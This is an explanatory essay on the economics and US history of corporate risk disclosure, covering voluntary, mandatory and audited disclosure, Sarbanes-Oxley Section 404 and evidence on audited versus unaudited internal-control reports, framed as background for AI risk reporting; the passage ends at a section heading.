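# How corporate risk disclosure moved from voluntary to mandatory and audited, and what this implies for AI risk reporting

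## What do voluntary, mandatory and assured disclosure mean?

A risk disclosure is a company's published statement about a risk it runs or creates, or about how it manages that risk. Examples include a bank's description of the controls that keep fraud out of its books, an oil company's figure for its greenhouse gas emissions, a retailer's description of how it protects customer data, and an AI developer's plan for keeping its models from causing a catastrophe. At first, companies published most such statements voluntarily. Governments later made some of them mandatory, and in some cases also required assurance, which is an independent professional's conclusion on whether a statement is reliable, judged against set criteria. The person or firm giving that conclusion is the auditor, who need not be an accountant.

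### The stages of disclosure

Disclosure of a given subject can sit at any of five stages.

| Stage | Who decides what the company publishes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary statement | The company | Nobody, unless the company hires someone |
| Official guidance | The company, with a government agency's advice on what to cover | Nobody, unless the company hires someone |
| Required statement | Lawmakers or a regulator | No outside auditor; often a company officer signs it |
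| Required statement with limited assurance | Lawmakers or a regulator | An auditor, who does a restricted set of tests |
| Required statement with reasonable assurance | Lawmakers or a regulator | An auditor, who tests about as thoroughly as in a financial audit |

Disclosure on a subject can stop at any stage. US companies' cybersecurity reports to investors are mandatory but unaudited, while Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires reasonable assurance of larger listed companies' reports on their financial controls. Lawmakers can also skip a stage or go back one.

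A self-attestation is a company's signed statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. It can still carry legal weight. In *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, Leuz and Wysocki (2015) describe disclosure regulation as including an authority that writes the rules, monitoring of whether companies follow them, enforcement, and penalties. A company that publishes a false required statement may therefore face a fine or a lawsuit even if no auditor checked it. An audit takes place before readers rely on the statement, while a penalty usually comes after something has gone wrong.

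### What an auditor does

The company's managers write the statement and are responsible for it. The auditor tests it and reports a conclusion. The users (investors, lenders, customers, people living near a plant) rely on the statement and mostly have no way to check it themselves. The overseer, usually a government agency, writes the rules, punishes breaches, and in some fields also inspects the auditors. Awkwardly, the company normally picks and pays the auditor, although the auditor's conclusion is for the users.

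An auditor needs four things. The first is a statement specific enough to be false, such as "we had four outages last year" rather than "we take safety seriously". The second is criteria, a written standard that defines an outage so that two competent auditors looking at the same company would reach about the same conclusion. The third is evidence, which requires access to logs, records, staff and sites. The fourth is independence from the company, because a conclusion from someone with a stake in it adds little to the company's own word.

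Auditors offer two levels of confidence. The sample conclusions below follow the usual professional wording, applied to an invented company's emissions figure.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | High, though short of certainty | Lower, and variable from one engagement to the next |
| Typical work | Testing samples of records, recalculating figures, visiting sites, testing the company's internal controls | Mainly questioning staff and comparing figures for oddities, with more work where something looks off |
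| Form | Positive | Negative |
| Sample conclusion | "In our opinion, the company's 2025 emissions figure is fairly stated, in all material respects, under the stated criteria." | "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the company's 2025 emissions figure is not fairly stated, in all material respects, under the stated criteria." |

"Material" means large enough to change a reader's decision. The value of "nothing came to our attention" depends heavily on how hard the auditor looked, but a hurried reader may take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

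At either level, an auditor may be checking compliance or adequacy. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own plan require. An adequacy assessment checks whether the measures, if followed, reduce the risk enough. Suppose a factory's fire plan calls for two drills a year and a clear stairwell. A compliance auditor looks up the drill records and walks down the stairs. An adequacy assessor asks whether three hundred people could get down that one stairwell before the smoke reached them, and the answer may be no even if the factory has followed its plan exactly. The plan itself provides the criteria for compliance, but before anyone can assess adequacy, somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable and which measures achieve it. The annual audits that Illinois will require of AI developers from 2028 face this difficulty.

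### Why economists expected voluntary disclosure to be enough

In the early 1980s, economists had a good argument that mandatory disclosure was unnecessary. It responded to the "lemons" problem, which George Akerlof described in 1970. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, all of them sell at one price, and sellers of bad products benefit from staying silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, replied that buyers can infer low quality from that silence. In his example, a seller has a sealed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six.

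The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose Ash is worth $100 million, Birch $90 million, Cedar $50 million and Dogwood $40 million. Each firm knows its own worth and can prove it at no cost. Investors know the four values but not which firm has which.

- If all four keep quiet, investors pay the average, $70 million, for each. Ash and Birch are worth more than that, so they publish.
- Investors now know that the two silent firms are worth $50 million and $40 million, and pay $45 million for either. Cedar publishes.
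- Dogwood is the only one left. Investors pay $40 million for it whether it publishes or not.

Economists call this unravelling, and it happens whatever the numbers. Investors will pay only the average value of the firms that stay silent, and the best of those firms is worth more than that, so it discloses. Investors don't need any history with the firms to reach this conclusion. Grossman stresses that they can work it out at once from what each kind of seller would find profitable, and that it holds even for a monopolist whom buyers will never meet again.

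Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* with what he called a persuasion game, in which a salesman may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is extreme scepticism, treating anything withheld as bad news, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing, though his argument assumes a separate law against lying. He also thought compulsion could do harm. Securities law requires a company that issues stock to disclose every material fact, and buyers who lose money can sue over omissions. Companies protect themselves by disclosing so much, some of it irrelevant, that readers can no longer pick out the facts that matter.

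### Where the argument fails

Grossman warned that his policy conclusion should be treated "with extreme caution", because it would not hold if disclosure was costly. Robert Verrecchia analyzed costly disclosure in a 1983 paper. In his later survey, *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), he restates the result and says the most persuasive kind of cost is that competitors can use the information.

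If publishing costs each of the four firms $15 million in business lost to rivals, Ash and Birch still publish, netting $85 million and $75 million. Cedar would net $35 million by publishing but gets $45 million by staying silent alongside Dogwood, so it doesn't publish, and investors never learn which of the two is which. If publishing costs $50 million, no firm publishes, because even Ash would net only $50 million, compared with $70 million if it stays silent.

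Verrecchia's own version has a continuous range of news in place of four firms. A firm holds private news Y about next period's demand, and outsiders know only that Y lies somewhere between −k and k, with every value equally likely. The firm makes x units and sells them at a price of α + βY − x, where α and β are positive constants and α is at least βk. It does best by making (α + βY)/2 units, which brings in revenue of (α + βY)²/4. Publishing Y costs c. The firm publishes when its revenue minus c exceeds the revenue that investors would expect of a silent firm, and the break-even point is

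Ŷ = −[3α + βk − √(9(α − βk)² + 96c)] / 4β

When c is zero, the break-even point is −k, the worst possible news, and every firm publishes. As c rises, so does the break-even point, and more of the bad and middling news stays hidden. Investors in the model are fully rational. They know that silence is bad news on average, but they cannot tell how bad a particular silent firm's news is.

Investors' doubt about what a company knows has a similar effect. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping any competitor. One explanation, which Verrecchia's survey traces to Dye among others, is that investors may be unsure whether the manager has the information. Suppose publishing is free again for the four firms, but there is an even chance that any given firm has never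 measured its own worth, and a firm that hasn't cannot prove it. Ash and Birch publish if they know their worth. A silent firm might not know its worth, in which case it is worth $70 million on average, or it might be Cedar or Dogwood hiding what it knows. Weighing those chances, investors pay about $62 million for it. Cedar and Dogwood now do much better by staying silent than by publishing, and a firm that has no data gets about $8 million less than its average worth because investors can't tell it apart from them. This failure seems the most relevant to new kinds of risk, which many companies really have not measured.

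Economists still build on both ideas. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model a manager who faces one or the other. They find that when disclosure is costly, managers disclose more often in more liquid markets, but that doubt about what the manager knows can reverse this relationship.

Everything so far assumes that nobody lies, or that a lie would soon be discovered. Grossman limited his main result to claims that anyone can check for free after the sale, like the number of oranges in a box. He noted that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is different, because nobody has specified what "best" means. When investors cannot check a statement, Dogwood can claim to be worth $100 million as easily as Ash can, so investors have good reason to ignore both. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. They can convey some information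 if the speaker's and listener's interests are similar enough, but the interests of sellers and buyers seldom are.

Grossman proposed warranties for claims that are too costly to check. For example, a lawyer who cannot prove her skill can offer to charge $1,000 if she loses and $10,000 if she wins. A warranty requires that both sides can observe the outcome and that the seller can pay when it is bad, so it is of little use for rare, enormous losses.

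Milgrom pointed out that full disclosure follows only if the buyer can verify that the seller has reported everything it knows, as well as verify the individual facts. He also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts out of many. The seller then reports the few most favourable facts, all of them true, as companies often do in long corporate responsibility reports.

The last way unravelling can fail is when a firm's risks harm people other than its investors. Unravelling depends on investors paying less for shares in firms that stay silent. Suppose the four firms differ only in how much they pollute a river, and the cost falls on people downstream. Investors then have no financial reason to mark a silent firm down, so unravelling never starts. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), a review of research on social and environmental reporting,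 makes the general point that such harms may not matter to investors because the firm does not bear them. It adds that some investors care about these harms for their own sake, which makes it harder to separate harms that matter to investors from harms that don't. It is uncertain how much the point matters in practice. Leuz and Wysocki call evidence on effects beyond the reporting firm central to the case for regulation, but found very little of it.

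### What a mandate adds, and what assurance adds

These failures call for different remedies. A mandate can make companies publish information they would otherwise withhold because publishing is costly or because only outsiders would benefit. Where companies may not have the information, the mandate has to require them to measure as well as publish. Grossman conceded that a mandate can also help when readers do not know what to ask. He gave the example of a house, which has so many possible defects that it is cheaper to make the seller list the ones he knows of.

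Comparability is a separate reason to mandate disclosure, even where companies already publish plenty. Christensen and colleagues report that 83% of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission put some sustainability information in their filings. Investors still complained that they could not compare companies, and about half of registered companies offered fairly generic text. Common definitions and a common format might have made the filings comparable, which more voluntary reporting of that kind would not have done.

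Assurance concerns whether the statements are true, which has little to do with either of these reasons. It addresses the cheap-talk problem because an auditor can check what readers cannot, and would reject Dogwood's claim to be worth $100 million. A government can therefore require disclosure without assurance and get comparable statements of uncertain accuracy, while a company can buy assurance without any mandate to make the statements it chooses to publish more credible. Assurance brings out hidden information only if the criteria require completeness. An auditor who must conclude whether a company has reported all its serious incidents is testing the same claim that Milgrom's buyer had to be able to verify. If the criteria cover only the incidents the company chose to list, the auditor can approve every line of a misleading report.

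## How did reports on financial controls become mandatory and audited?

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment or comparing the ledger with the bank statement every month. US companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Their auditors have long looked at the controls behind those accounts to decide how many transactions to check, and they checked fewer when the controls looked sound. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote this practice into its rules in 1941, according to the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003). The annual report included the auditor's opinion on the accounts but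 nothing about the controls.

The SEC first proposed audited public reports on controls in 1979. Large listed companies first had to file them for fiscal years ending in late 2004.

### A legal duty without a report

In the 1970s it came out that US businesses had falsified their records to hide millions of dollars in questionable or illegal payments, some of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Besides banning bribery abroad, the law required companies registered with the SEC to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. The controls had to give reasonable assurance that, among other things, staff carried out transactions only as management had authorized.

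Companies did not have to tell anyone whether the controls worked. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, a study group on the role of auditors, recommended public reports on controls, according to the SEC Historical Society's *A Political Hotbed*. *The Accounting Profession* (1996), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed reform proposals since 1972 and concluded that boards, auditors and regulators had no way to follow up without such reports.

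On April 30, 1979, the SEC proposed requiring companies to report on their financial controls. Management would state in the annual report whether the controls gave the assurances that the 1977 law required, and an independent accountant would examine that statement and report on it. Large US companies have had to do much the same since 2004.

Two objections dominated, as Akers (1991), in *SEC Proposed Rules on Report of Management Responsibilities*, recounts. One was the cost of the accountant's work. The other came from the 1977 law itself. Inadequate controls were now illegal, so a manager who reported a weakness would in effect confess to a violation. Grundfest and Berueffy (1989), in *The Treadway Commission Report*, add that many commentators suspected the SEC of wanting evidence for enforcement cases more than information for stockholders. (Grundfest was an SEC commissioner at the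 time.)

Meanwhile the accounting profession was working on a voluntary alternative. The SEC staff memo *Reports by Accountants on Internal Accounting Control* (1979) describes a draft standard for auditors whom companies chose to hire to give a public opinion on their controls. The auditor would say whether the company had any material weaknesses, meaning flaws that left "more than a relatively low risk" of significant errors going undetected. This was stricter than the 1977 act, because the auditor would report a flaw even if fixing it would cost more than it was worth, while a company could leave such a flaw in place and still comply with the act. The profession did not want auditors to have to second-guess managers' cost estimates. The SEC's staff accepted this reasoning but worried that fewer companies would volunteer for such an examination.

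The draft also barred auditors from publishing a conclusion about controls based only on an ordinary audit. The amount of control testing varied so much between audits that readers could not have known how much to rely on the conclusion.

On May 28, 1980, SEC chairman Harold Williams backed his staff's advice to withdraw the proposal to require reports on controls. In *Opening Statement of the Honorable Harold M. Williams* (1980), he said he was pleased with how companies and accountants had responded. The aim, he said, was to make clear that managers were responsible for controls, and if that could happen without mandatory reports, "so much the better". In its withdrawal notice, published in the *News Digest* (1980), the SEC said it would monitor voluntary reporting until the spring of 1982 and then reconsider.

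### The Treadway Commission and a weaker proposal

The SEC did not propose another rule until 1988, after a new run of business failures. Two government-bond dealers, Drysdale and E.S.M., were among the firms that failed in the early and mid-1980s, and Congress held hearings on whether better auditing could have prevented the losses. In 1985 five accounting organizations set up and funded an inquiry chaired by James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner.

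The Treadway Commission, formally the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), concluded that no company was immune from fraudulent reporting and that prevention had to start with top management. It tried to measure how common such fraud was but gave up because undetected frauds can't be counted. The lack of an estimate weakened the case for its recommendations. Grundfest and Berueffy quote another SEC commissioner, who noted that the Commission was candid about the considerable costs of its recommendations, but that generalizations about the cost of doing nothing were "too vague". The closest thing to a measurement was a tally of 119 cases the SEC brought against public companies between July 1981 and August 1986. In 45% of them, the SEC alleged fraud arising from a breakdown in controls.

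The commission recommended that the SEC require every public company to publish a report signed by its chief executive and its top finance or accounting officer. The signers would accept responsibility for the accounts and controls and state whether they thought the controls worked. The SEC proposed a similar rule in the summer of 1988. Auditors would only have to read management's report and point out anything that conflicted with the accounts, which was much less than the 1979 version had asked of them.

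Akers analyzed comment letters from 115 respondents. Most supported the basic idea, and about 40% already published a management report on controls. But roughly 80% of those who addressed the point opposed having to say whether their controls were effective, mainly because the SEC had supplied no definite criteria. They expected managers to write either boilerplate or something more specific that would mislead readers who did not know what standard managers had used. Most also rejected the auditor's light role, arguing that auditors who feared lawsuits would do far more than read the report.

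In January 1991 Akers described the proposal as still pending, although GAO says it was withdrawn in the 1980s. GAO gives cost as the main reason for dropping both this proposal and the 1979 one.

### Why banks came first

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and mostly make home loans. The federal government insures their deposits, as it does those in ordinary banks, so when thrifts failed in large numbers in the 1980s, the losses fell on public insurance funds and then on taxpayers. GAO estimated that the clean-up could cost $500 billion.

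GAO reviewed regulators' files on failed institutions. Its *Thrift Failures* (1989) covers 26 thrifts that accounted for more than half of the thrift insurer's estimated losses over 21 months, and *Bank Failures* (1989) covers the 184 insured banks that failed in 1987. In both groups, GAO found that serious control weaknesses had contributed significantly to virtually every failure. *Accounting and Auditing Reforms Urgently Needed* (1991) covers 39 banks that failed in 1988 and 1989. Regulators had cited serious control problems as a significant cause of failure at 33 of them. At one, a director ignored a regulator's order and drained more than $250 million into a mortgage company he controlled.

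GAO studied only institutions that had failed, so it could not tell how many healthy banks had equally bad controls. Its evidence on the banks' own reports is harder to dismiss. Banks sent regulators unaudited figures every quarter, and regulators used them to decide which banks needed attention. After the 39 banks failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, revalued their assets, and the reserves needed for losses rose from $2.1 billion to $9.4 billion. Loose accounting rules explained much of the gap. But 23 of the 39 had not been audited in the year before they failed, and four had never been audited.

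The insurance fund needed new money, which only Congress could authorize. In *Deposit Insurance Reform*, Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told the House banking committee that accounting and auditing reforms were essential to any law refinancing the fund. Congress included them in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA). Management of a large bank or thrift had to report each year on whether the institution's controls were effective, and an independent auditor had to attest to that report. The institution also needed an audit committee of directors independent of management to oversee the accounts. The FDIC applied the rules to institutions with at least $500 million in assets, for fiscal years beginning after 1992. It has since raised the threshold for the control reports to $5 billion.

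Large banks therefore had to publish an assessment of their controls, with an auditor's conclusion on it, more than a decade before other companies did. The requirements differed because of who bore the losses from failure. When an ordinary company failed, investors and lenders lost money, and the SEC could weigh their interests against the cost of reporting. When an insured bank failed, the government could also lose money, and GAO considered auditors' reports on controls necessary wherever public funds were at risk.

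The audits themselves seem to have been weak. In a 2006 speech, *Remarks of Board Member Charles D. Niemeier*, Niemeier said that auditors had little guidance and that some did minimal testing, sometimes covering the controls in rotation over three years. He sat on the board that later replaced this regime, so he had reason to describe it unfavorably. But Susan Bies, a governor of the Federal Reserve, also complained in 2003 that some bank auditors glossed over deficiencies they knew about.

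### COSO supplies the criteria

The companies that objected in 1988 to assessing their controls without a standard had a fair point, and the Treadway Commission had anticipated it by calling for common guidance. Its five sponsors, now calling themselves the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), published that guidance in September 1992 as *Internal Control: Integrated Framework*. COSO defined internal control as a process, run by a company's directors, managers and staff, that gives reasonable assurance of reliable financial reporting, effective operations and compliance with the law. It divided the process into five components. Here is how they might apply to a company worried about paying fake suppliers:

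| Component | Question about the company |
|---|---|
| Control environment | Do senior managers discipline people who bypass the payment rules, including their friends? |
| Risk assessment | Has anyone worked out how an employee could invent a supplier? |
| Control activities | Do different people approve new suppliers and release payments? |
| Information and communication | Do clerks see the records they need, and know whom to tell about an odd invoice? |
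| Monitoring | Does someone check that the separation of duties still happens in practice? |

A manager could now state that controls were effective at year-end under the COSO framework, and an auditor could test that claim. GAO judged the criteria adequate for the purpose, and in 1995 the accounting profession wrote COSO's definition into its auditing standards. But the framework described good control in general terms and left open how many individual controls an auditor should test, and how thoroughly.

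Accountants had resisted giving public opinions on controls, partly for fear of lawsuits, but they changed their position at about the same time. In June 1993 the board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the main professional body, urged the SEC to require a management report on controls with an auditor's report attached. The next year GAO recommended extending the bank rules to companies that dealt in complex derivatives, some of which had just suffered large losses. The SEC still refused. It cited cost and the old worry about admitting violations of the 1977 law, and it was reluctant to interfere in how companies governed themselves.

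Voluntary reporting had been running for 14 years when GAO sampled the annual reports of Fortune 1,000 companies in 1994. About two-thirds contained a management report of some kind, but only about a third of those reports gave a conclusion on whether controls were effective. Fewer than 2% of the companies had published an audited report on their controls.

Verrecchia's account of costly disclosure fits the record better than Grossman's unravelling argument, under which companies with good controls would have paid auditors to prove it and investors would have marked down the rest. An audit of controls was expensive, and managers told the SEC that the benefit came from their own review and the auditor's added nothing. Professional investors wanted more auditor involvement in controls, according to a study for the accountants' institute, but evidently not enough of them were penalizing companies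 that went without. In 1996 GAO predicted that auditors would eventually report on controls, "either because of market demand or some systemic crisis".

### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trader that had used off-balance-sheet partnerships to hide debt, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had inflated its profits by recording about $3.8 billion of running costs as investments. Arthur Andersen, which had audited both companies and sold them consulting services, collapsed after the scandal. In the same months, the SEC charged that since at least 1995 senior managers at Xerox had regularly ordered changes to subsidiaries' figures before investors saw them. Niemeier argued that better controls would have kept such managers from hiding these changes.

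President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 2002. Several of its sections bear on reports about controls.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, in every quarterly and annual report, that the report is accurate, that they are responsible for the company's controls, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by people who work on the controls. Section 906 requires a separate certification, and an officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is willful.

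Section 404(a), in the U.S. Code's *Management assessment of internal controls*, requires each annual report to state management's responsibility for controls and assess how effective they were at year-end. Under Section 404(b), the firm that audits the company's accounts must also attest to management's assessment as part of the audit engagement. The SEC's rules of June 2003 implemented both parts and required management to name the framework it had used. Perkins Coie's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Relating to Management's Report* (2003) advised companies that they could meet the requirements by adopting a COSO framework.

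Two provisions help auditors and investigators get honest information. Section 303 forbids officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor to make the accounts misleading. Section 806 lets employees of listed companies seek reinstatement and back pay if they suffer retaliation for reporting suspected fraud.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision. It writes the standards for audits of listed companies, and it inspects and can discipline the firms that do them. Previously the profession had written its own auditing standards, and since 1977 firms had checked one another through a peer-review program. GAO had warned in 1996 that auditors' worries about liability were influencing the standards and limiting how much work an audit involved. The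 act also moved the hiring and firing of auditors from management to the audit committee.

### The first audit standard and its replacement

Congress left it to the PCAOB to decide what an audit of controls involved, and the board wrote the 180-page Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2). While drafting it, the board's staff talked to bank regulators about their experience with the 1991 law and borrowed from a draft by the auditing profession's own standard-setters. The SEC approved AS 2 on June 17, 2004 (SEC, *Concept Release Concerning Management's Reports on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, 2006). Large companies had to comply for fiscal years ending on or after November 15 that year, so auditors had five months to learn the standard.

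The first year was expensive, and companies were angry. Audit firms hired heavily, but some still had to drop smaller clients for lack of staff. The SEC Historical Society attributes the cost to several coinciding causes, the first of which was a backlog. The 1977 law had required adequate controls for 27 years, but many companies had never documented or tested theirs, and now they had to do both and fix the problems they found. Board members called this deferred maintenance. They were defending their own standard, but the companies' filings support their description. Close to 16% of the larger companies reported a material weakness in the first year.

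Auditors also did unnecessary work. Afraid of falling short of the new standard, some teams listed every control they could find and tested as many as possible. The PCAOB criticized this approach as bottom-up in a November 2005 report on its first inspections. A retailer's auditor working bottom-up might test the sign-off on every store's petty cash. An auditor working top-down would first ask where a large error in the retailer's accounts could arise, such as in the valuation of unsold stock, and then concentrate on the controls that would catch it.

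AS 2 was written for auditors, and the SEC had issued no guidance on how companies should do their own assessments. At a public roundtable in April 2005, companies complained that their auditors were in effect running both the audit and management's assessment. Less than a week later, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial called Section 404 costly and especially hard on small firms. At another meeting, an executive of a company developing childhood vaccines said AS 2 was "killing babies" by diverting research money to audit fees.

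Trade associations and many listed companies lobbied for relief from the requirement, while investor groups and the largest accounting firms wanted to keep it. The accounting firms were earning more from it, and also said their clients were beginning to benefit. Christopher Cox, who became chairman of the SEC in August 2005, pushed for cheaper compliance, and the SEC repeatedly postponed the deadline for small companies. One of the SEC's senior accountants understood that President Bush had told Cox to make fixing Section 404 his top priority.

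The PCAOB proposed a replacement for AS 2, Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS 5), in December 2006 and adopted it on May 24, 2007. AS 5 directs auditors to work from the top down and to put the most effort where the risk of a significant error is greatest. AS 2 had defined a material weakness by a "more than remote" likelihood that a significant error would get past the controls. AS 5 changed this to a "reasonable possibility", which the board hoped would stop auditors from chasing very unlikely errors. Auditors also stopped giving a separate opinion on management's assessment and now give one directly on the controls. The SEC made matching changes. *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (SEC, 2006) proposed guidance for managers, and the SEC (2007) added a definition of material weakness to its rules and revised the requirements for the auditor's report.

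Opinions differ on how much this weakened the requirement. Niemeier called the change "a distinction without a difference" because the core principles had survived. An executive at the accounting firm KPMG recalled that the PCAOB spent three years telling auditors they did too little, then told them they did too much.

### Was it scandal or groundwork?

Scandal almost entirely explains when reports on financial controls became mandatory and audited. The SEC had twice proposed requiring them under its existing powers and had twice backed down. It still did not require them after criteria for judging controls existed and accountants had come to support the idea. In 1980 it had chosen to rely on voluntary reports instead, but these had led to almost no outside checking by 1994. Nothing in the record suggests that the SEC was about to change its mind when Enron failed.

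Most scandals did not make reports on controls mandatory. The bribery cases led to a duty to maintain controls, but not to report on them. The failures of the early 1980s led to an inquiry and a proposal that the SEC later dropped, and the derivatives losses of 1994 led to a recommendation that the SEC rejected. Congress required reports after the thrift collapse, but only from the institutions whose losses it was covering. WorldCom seems to have made the difference in 2002. The Senate banking committee had approved the bill containing Section 404 by 17 votes to 4 on June 18, a week before WorldCom's admission. The full Senate passed it 97 to 0 on July 15.

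The committee had settled on audited control reports before WorldCom, and Section 404 followed the pattern of the 1991 bank law. Most of what Section 404 required of companies and auditors had an earlier version.

| Requirement after 2002 | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Companies must maintain adequate controls | Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, 1977 |
| Management publishes an assessment of them | SEC proposals of 1979 and 1988; bank law of 1991 |
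| An auditor reports on the assessment | SEC proposal of 1979; bank law of 1991 |
| Senior officers sign | Treadway recommendation, 1987 |
| Management names its criteria | COSO framework, 1992 |
| Auditors report material weaknesses | Draft standard for voluntary engagements, 1979 |
| A public body inspects auditors | No close precedent; firms had reviewed one another since 1977 |

Without these precedents, Congress would probably still have passed some law in July 2002, since by then hardly anyone in either chamber was voting no. But that law would have been much less likely to include an audit of controls that accountants were willing to perform, against criteria that companies already knew. The precedents lacked only a tested method for deciding how much checking is enough. A decade of bank audits had not produced one, and the PCAOB needed two standards in three years to work it out,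 at companies' expense.

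## Did auditing make reports on financial controls more truthful?

US companies have reported on their financial controls under four arrangements. Before 2004, reporting was voluntary for everyone except large banks. Since then, larger listed companies have had to publish management's assessment together with an auditor's opinion. Small listed companies have had to publish only management's assessment, starting with fiscal years ending after mid-December 2007. The fourth arrangement covers companies that went from audited reports back to unaudited ones, mainly low-revenue firms that the SEC exempted in 2020.

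When reporting was voluntary, hardly any company admitted to a material weakness in its financial controls. In fiscal 2022 more than 1,700 did, and about 85% of them had no auditor's opinion on those controls. The legal duty to report therefore accounts for most of the admissions, and the effect of auditing is harder to isolate.

### What companies volunteered

Among 600 companies that the accountants' institute tracked, the share publishing some statement of management's responsibilities rose from 3% in 1977 to 43% in 1980, while the SEC was proposing to require one. It then levelled off at 55% to 60% for most of the 1990s. *An Empirical Investigation of Corporate Voluntary Disclosure of Management's Responsibilities for Financial Reporting* (El-Gazzar and Fornaro, 2003) reports these figures and also examines a random sample of 500 firms from 1996 to 2000. Large and profitable firms were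 more likely to publish a statement, and firms in volatile businesses were less likely. Audit committees, institutional shareholders and outside auditors had little influence on the choice.

Most of these statements were bland. *Firm Characteristics and Voluntary Management Reports on Internal Control* (Bronson, Carcello and Raghunandan, 2006) looked specifically for reports on controls and found them at just over a third of the firms sampled. None mentioned a material weakness, and none came with an auditor's attestation. So many larger companies reported a weakness as soon as an auditor had to give an opinion that it is hard to believe every firm that had reported voluntarily had sound controls.

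Not publishing a control report was a weak sign of financial reporting problems. *Internal control reports and financial reporting problems* (McMullen, Raghunandan and Rama, 1996) studied companies that had faced an SEC enforcement action or had corrected their published earnings. The smaller companies in this group were much less likely to have published a control report than small companies in general. This fits Grossman's idea that a company's failure to disclose suggests bad news.

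### Reported weaknesses since 2004

Accountants call a report that controls were ineffective an adverse report. In *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023), Audit Analytics counted adverse reports for every year since the requirement began.

| Fiscal year | Adverse, with an auditor's opinion | Adverse, management's report only |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 15.8% | Not yet required |
| 2007 | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| 2010 | 3.5% | 32.3% |
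| 2014 | 6.0% | 40.8% |
| 2018 | 6.7% | 41.5% |
| 2022 | 7.6% | 39.9% |

The gap remained in fiscal 2025, the latest year counted. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* reports adverse rates of 3.8% for the largest filers and 37.3% for the smallest class, which doesn't need an auditor's opinion on its controls.

Small companies have weaker controls, so the 2022 figures don't show that managers are five times as candid when no auditor is involved. In 2022, 70% of the adverse management-only reports cited a shortage of trained accounting staff, and 61% cited a failure to separate duties. A company with one bookkeeper can't have one person approve a new supplier and another release the payment.

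The adverse rate is the share of companies that have a weakness multiplied by the share of those companies that admit it. Suppose 60 of 100 small companies have a weakness and 40 of those admit it, while 8 of 100 large companies have one and 7 of those admit it. The adverse rate is 40% for the small companies and 7% for the large ones, but the large companies report more truthfully, because seven-eighths of those with a weakness admit it, compared with two-thirds among the small companies.

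Management assesses controls as they stand at year-end, so a weakness that an auditor finds in May and the company fixes by November need not appear in the annual report. An auditor can lower the adverse rate by getting controls repaired before year-end. Managers may also tighten controls in advance because they know someone will test them. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) compared management's and auditors' conclusions wherever a company had both, and found only two disagreements. An investor who has read management's report therefore learns almost nothing more from the auditor's, and whatever effect the auditor has comes before publication.

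Companies often leave weak financial controls unrepaired after reporting them when no auditor checks their reports. Among the smallest class of filers, about 25% reported ineffective controls four years in a row through 2024, compared with 0.4% of the largest. Many of these small companies have apparently decided that an adverse report every year costs less than hiring another accountant.

### Companies that had to correct their accounts

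Researchers can't count the control weaknesses that companies hide, so they infer them from restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published. A company that has to correct a large error probably had a control that should have caught it but didn't.

Canada is a useful comparison because it requires management to report on controls and disclose any material weakness, but does not require an auditor's opinion. For *What Canada teaches us about internal controls* (2019), Pozen and Olga Usvyatsky examined all 78 restatements by Canadian-listed companies between 2009 and 2016, excluding very small companies and those also listed in the United States. Only 18 led the company to disclose a material weakness. Some restatements were technical, so Pozen narrowed the set to 43 that mattered to investors, either because they cut net income by at least 5% or because of circumstances such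 as fraud. Of those, 14 led to a disclosure. Orca Exploration reduced its income by 30% and reported no weakness. Martinrea International also reported none, although a division's controller had committed fraud.

The Canadian record supports Pozen's conclusion that managers need outside prodding. It does not show that the prodding has to be an audit of controls, because the study has no US comparison group. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) provides a rough comparison. In a random sample of 100 US restatements from 2022 and 2023, it found that management acknowledged ineffective controls in 93. Fifty-six of the 100 companies were exempt from the auditor's opinion on controls. Even if all seven companies that acknowledged no problem were exempt, 49 of the 56 exempt companies, or 88%, did acknowledge one, compared with 33% in Canada. Managers without audited controls were therefore much more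 likely to admit problems in the US than in Canada, at least once the error was public. US guidance treats a restatement of a material error as an indicator of a control weakness, which makes it hard for managers to claim that their controls were effective. SEC enforcement may also play a part.

### Companies on either side of a threshold

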